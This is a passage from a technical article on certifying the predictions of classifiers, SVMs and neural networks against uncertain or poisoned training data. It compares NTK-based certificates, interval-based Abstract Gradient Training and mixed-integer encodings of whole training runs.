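| BabyProduct | 58.9% | 66.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Supreme | 87.7% | 96.8% | 15% | 100% |
| Bank | 55.8% | 64.3% | 93% | 52% |
| Puma | 74.7% | 79.4% | 63% | 40% |

On three of the four datasets, most of the incomplete examples needed cleaning before every validation prediction was certain. This stopping rule is demanding, since a single uncertain prediction keeps the cleaning going. Much of the gain in accuracy came before that point.

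The experiment also relaxes the assumption that the true value is among the candidates. Each missing number had only five candidates, such as the column's mean and its minimum, and the simulated cleaner chose the one closest to the true value. A prediction that is certain for those five values could still change for a value between them.

### Naive Bayes and decision trees

Naive Bayes allows an exact check for a similar reason. It scores each class by multiplying the class's frequency by the frequency of each of the test input's feature values among that class's training examples. If the labels are known, a missing value affects only the score of its own example's class. The predicted class's score is lowest when none of its missing values match the test input, and a rival's score is highest when all of its missing values match. A single repair can produce both scores (if each feature has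 a possible value other than the test input's), so comparing them shows whether the rival can win. Decision trees are harder to certify because changing a few examples can change the tree's first split, and therefore everything below it. Gosch and colleagues list two certificates for trees, by Drews and colleagues (2020) and Meyer and colleagues (2021), which cover inserted and deleted examples. Both use abstract interpretation, which computes a set that contains every possible outcome but may also contain impossible ones, so their guarantees are sound but can be incomplete.

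### Neural networks have no single trained model

A neural network's training loss is not convex, so gradient descent can end at different models depending on the random initial weights, the order of the examples, the step size and the number of steps. LabelCert's optimality conditions therefore don't determine which model training will produce.

A certificate can deal with this by replacing the network with a model that has a unique solution, which the neural tangent kernel (NTK) makes possible. Alternatively, it can fix the initial weights and the order of the examples and follow the training steps. Some methods that take this second approach bound each step, while others encode the whole training run exactly.

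### Transferring a certificate from the NTK to a network

When a network's weights are close to their initial values, its output is approximately linear in them, with a slope given by the output's gradient. If this gradient hardly changes during training, the network behaves like a linear model with the gradient as its features, which is why the neural tangent kernel (NTK) can describe it.

The network's second derivatives determine how much the gradient changes. Gosch and colleagues apply a result by Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) that the norm of the matrix of second derivatives is on the order of ln h/√h, where h is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. In the limit of infinite width, the gradient stays constant, so a network trained with the soft-margin loss matches the SVM. If we train the network with a regularised squared loss instead, it matches kernel ridge regression, so the sorting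 certificate for labels applies to it.

The same quantity bounds the difference between a finite network's output and the SVM's score. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the probability that the bound holds approaches 1 exponentially fast as the width h grows, but the bound itself shrinks slowly. Increasing the width from 1,000 to one million reduces ln h/√h from about 0.22 to 0.014, a factor of only about 16.

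The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so we can't calculate the possible error for a given network. If we could, the SVM's worst-case score would have to exceed that error, not just zero. The error bound would also have to hold for every dataset in the perturbation set and for the network's actual initial weights. Neither Gosch and colleagues nor Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this calculation for a particular network.

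Sosnin and colleagues object that NTK certificates may be incomplete for networks of finite width. A more serious concern is that the certificates may be unsound, because if the network is too narrow, its prediction may change even when the SVM's is certain. The equivalence also assumes a particular loss and weight scaling, so it doesn't automatically cover a network trained with another loss or stopped early.

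The experiments leave these questions open because they use only the kernel models. Gosch and colleagues mostly studied networks with one hidden layer and reported some results for two and four. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the kernels of similarly shallow networks, with a single convolutional layer for MNIST.

These methods don't simulate training, so their running time doesn't depend on the number of training steps. It depends mainly on the kind of uncertainty. Certification can take hours per node for perturbed features, but takes little more time than a sort for uncertain labels when C is small. On MNIST, certifying an ensemble against label flips took about eight seconds to four minutes per image, depending on the number of parts.

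A single model also did well with the squared loss on MNIST 1/7. Its certified accuracy was still close to 80 percent with enough flips to reduce the best ensemble's to zero.

### Carrying intervals through training

*Abstract Gradient Training* certifies networks of finite width by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every weight. In its simplest form, each training step works as follows:

1. Bound the gradient of each example over all weights within the current limits and all allowed changes to the example.
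2. Combine these bounds into limits on the average gradient, allowing for the worst changes within the budget.
3. Update the limits on the weights by subtracting the largest possible step from each lower limit and the smallest possible step from each upper limit.

After the last step, we bound the test scores over all the remaining weights. The prediction is certain if the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class. The method is sound because the limits always contain every model that training could have produced.

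However, the intervals can widen even when the possible models stay close together. Suppose a model with one weight w, which starts at 0, is trained on one example with input 1 and a label y between 0.9 and 1.1. With the loss ½(w − y)² and a step size of 0.1, each step subtracts 0.1(w − y) from w. The weight approaches y, so its possible values never span more than 0.2.

Interval arithmetic treats w and the gradient w − y as if they varied independently. To find the new lower limit, it starts from the lowest w and subtracts the largest gradient, which requires the highest w. The interval therefore widens by 10 percent at each step, plus 0.02 for the uncertain label.

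| Training steps | True range of w | Width of the computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23.3 |

From step 25 on, the computed interval includes zero, so we can no longer certify that w is positive, even though every weight that training could produce is above 0.8 by then.

In this example, writing the update as 0.9w + 0.1y fixes the problem, because w then appears only once. Neural networks have no equally simple fix, because the factor that multiplies the weights depends on second derivatives, which vary within the limits and can be positive or negative. Zonotopes reduce this kind of error for linear models.

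A network also loosens the bounds within each step, because its layers multiply uncertain weights by uncertain inputs and some units may be active for some of the possible weights and inactive for others. The intervals don't record which examples have changed. If the budget allows five changed examples, the bounds can cover a different five at every step, although a real adversary has to choose the same five throughout.

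Mohgaonkar and colleagues criticise the method for giving vacuous bounds after just a few training iterations, especially with several classes. They point out that earlier evaluations covered only small networks. For their comparison, they trained a linear layer for two epochs (passes through the data) on the CIFAR-10 features they used for their SVM. Their label certificate gave higher certified accuracy than the method did at every level of gradient clipping they tried. Clipping limits the size of each example's gradient and therefore the harm a wrong label can do.

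They attribute the difference to the looseness of the intervals, but the two certificates apply to different models. One model is a finite linear layer after two epochs, and the other is the limit of an infinitely wide network, so part of the gap could come from a real difference in robustness. An exact certificate for the linear layer would separate the two explanations.

The same researchers used the intervals to certify ensembles. They divided the CIFAR-10 training set into a few parts, trained a linear classifier on each and increased the number of label flips until the interval certificate failed. This gives a lower bound on the number of flips needed to change each classifier's vote. Adding up these bounds gave substantially higher certified accuracy than assuming that a single flip can change any vote. They used few parts because repeating the certificate for each number of flips took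 a lot of computation.

Abstract Gradient Training, in turn, criticises voting across separate parts of the data because it requires training many models. It also describes the work of Lorenz and colleagues (2024) as too narrow, because that work assumes small changes to all training examples rather than arbitrary changes to a few, and because its integer program covers only one training step. The Abstract Gradient Training framework allows integer programming over several steps, which tightens the bounds but takes longer. It can also bound the effect of removing someone's data, or show that a prediction needs less random noise to protect privacy.

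### Encoding the whole training run

The mixed-integer program of Sosnin and colleagues avoids this accumulated looseness because it includes every training step and requires the same dataset in all of them. If the solver finds the optimum, the certificate is exact for the unmodified training procedure, without clipping, an ensemble or an infinite-width approximation.

Most of the training calculations are sums and products, which the program can include directly. The rectified linear units need a switch. If a unit's input u lies between L and U, with L below zero and U above it, its output z = max(0, u) satisfies

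u ≤ z ≤ u − L(1 − a) and 0 ≤ z ≤ U a,

where a is 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 makes z equal to u, and setting a = 0 makes it zero. The same switch determines whether the gradient passes through the unit when the program calculates the next update. The hinge loss needs a switch of its own for each example at each step.

Programs of this kind already exist for certifying networks against changes to the test input. The weights in those programs are fixed, so multiplying them by a layer's inputs is linear. When the training data are uncertain, the weights and the inputs are both variables, and their products make the constraints quadratic.

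The program grows with the length of training. On the 80 Iris examples, the researchers trained a linear model for four epochs in batches of 20. These 16 steps use each example four times, so the hinge loss alone needs 320 switches. By the same count, a hidden layer with 50 rectified linear units would add 16,000.

Every experiment in the paper uses a single linear layer, so the method has not yet certified a network with hidden layers. The largest training set has 320 examples with ten features each, from a dataset on diabetes progression. The adversary could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each and tried to maximise the loss during training. The worst attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

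Three techniques speed up the solver, which had an hour and eight processor threads for each problem:

- To bound the scores of all test inputs, it solves two problems for one artificial input that can stand for any of them, instead of two problems per test input.
- When an adversary can replace examples entirely, the program keeps the replacements separate from the originals, so that unchanged examples retain tight bounds.
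- A local search retrains the model on many promising datasets at once and passes the worst one to the solver.

On the Iris data, the first two techniques mainly improved the certificate, while the local search found strong attacks sooner.

The local search also shows how small the solvable problems are. It can try every combination of up to about four label flips, which proves what the worst attack is. With 100 training examples, this takes about 4.1 million training runs. The full method's limit of five flips is only about one more than exhaustive retraining can handle. The full method has a clearer advantage when features can change, because there are then infinitely many possible datasets.

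Sosnin and colleagues argue that even if the solver runs out of time, its bound is at least as tight as the interval methods', because the program takes its initial limits from those methods. They attribute the interval methods' failure in their experiments to the small training sets. One replaced example contributes a twentieth of the average gradient in a batch of 20, but a thousandth in a batch of 1,000. The results therefore don't show how the interval methods perform on the larger datasets they were designed for.

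Since the certificate covers a single training run, each replacement has to appear in the same batches as the example it replaces. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed may change the prediction, and the certificate doesn't rule this out. An SVM avoids this problem because its optimum is unique.
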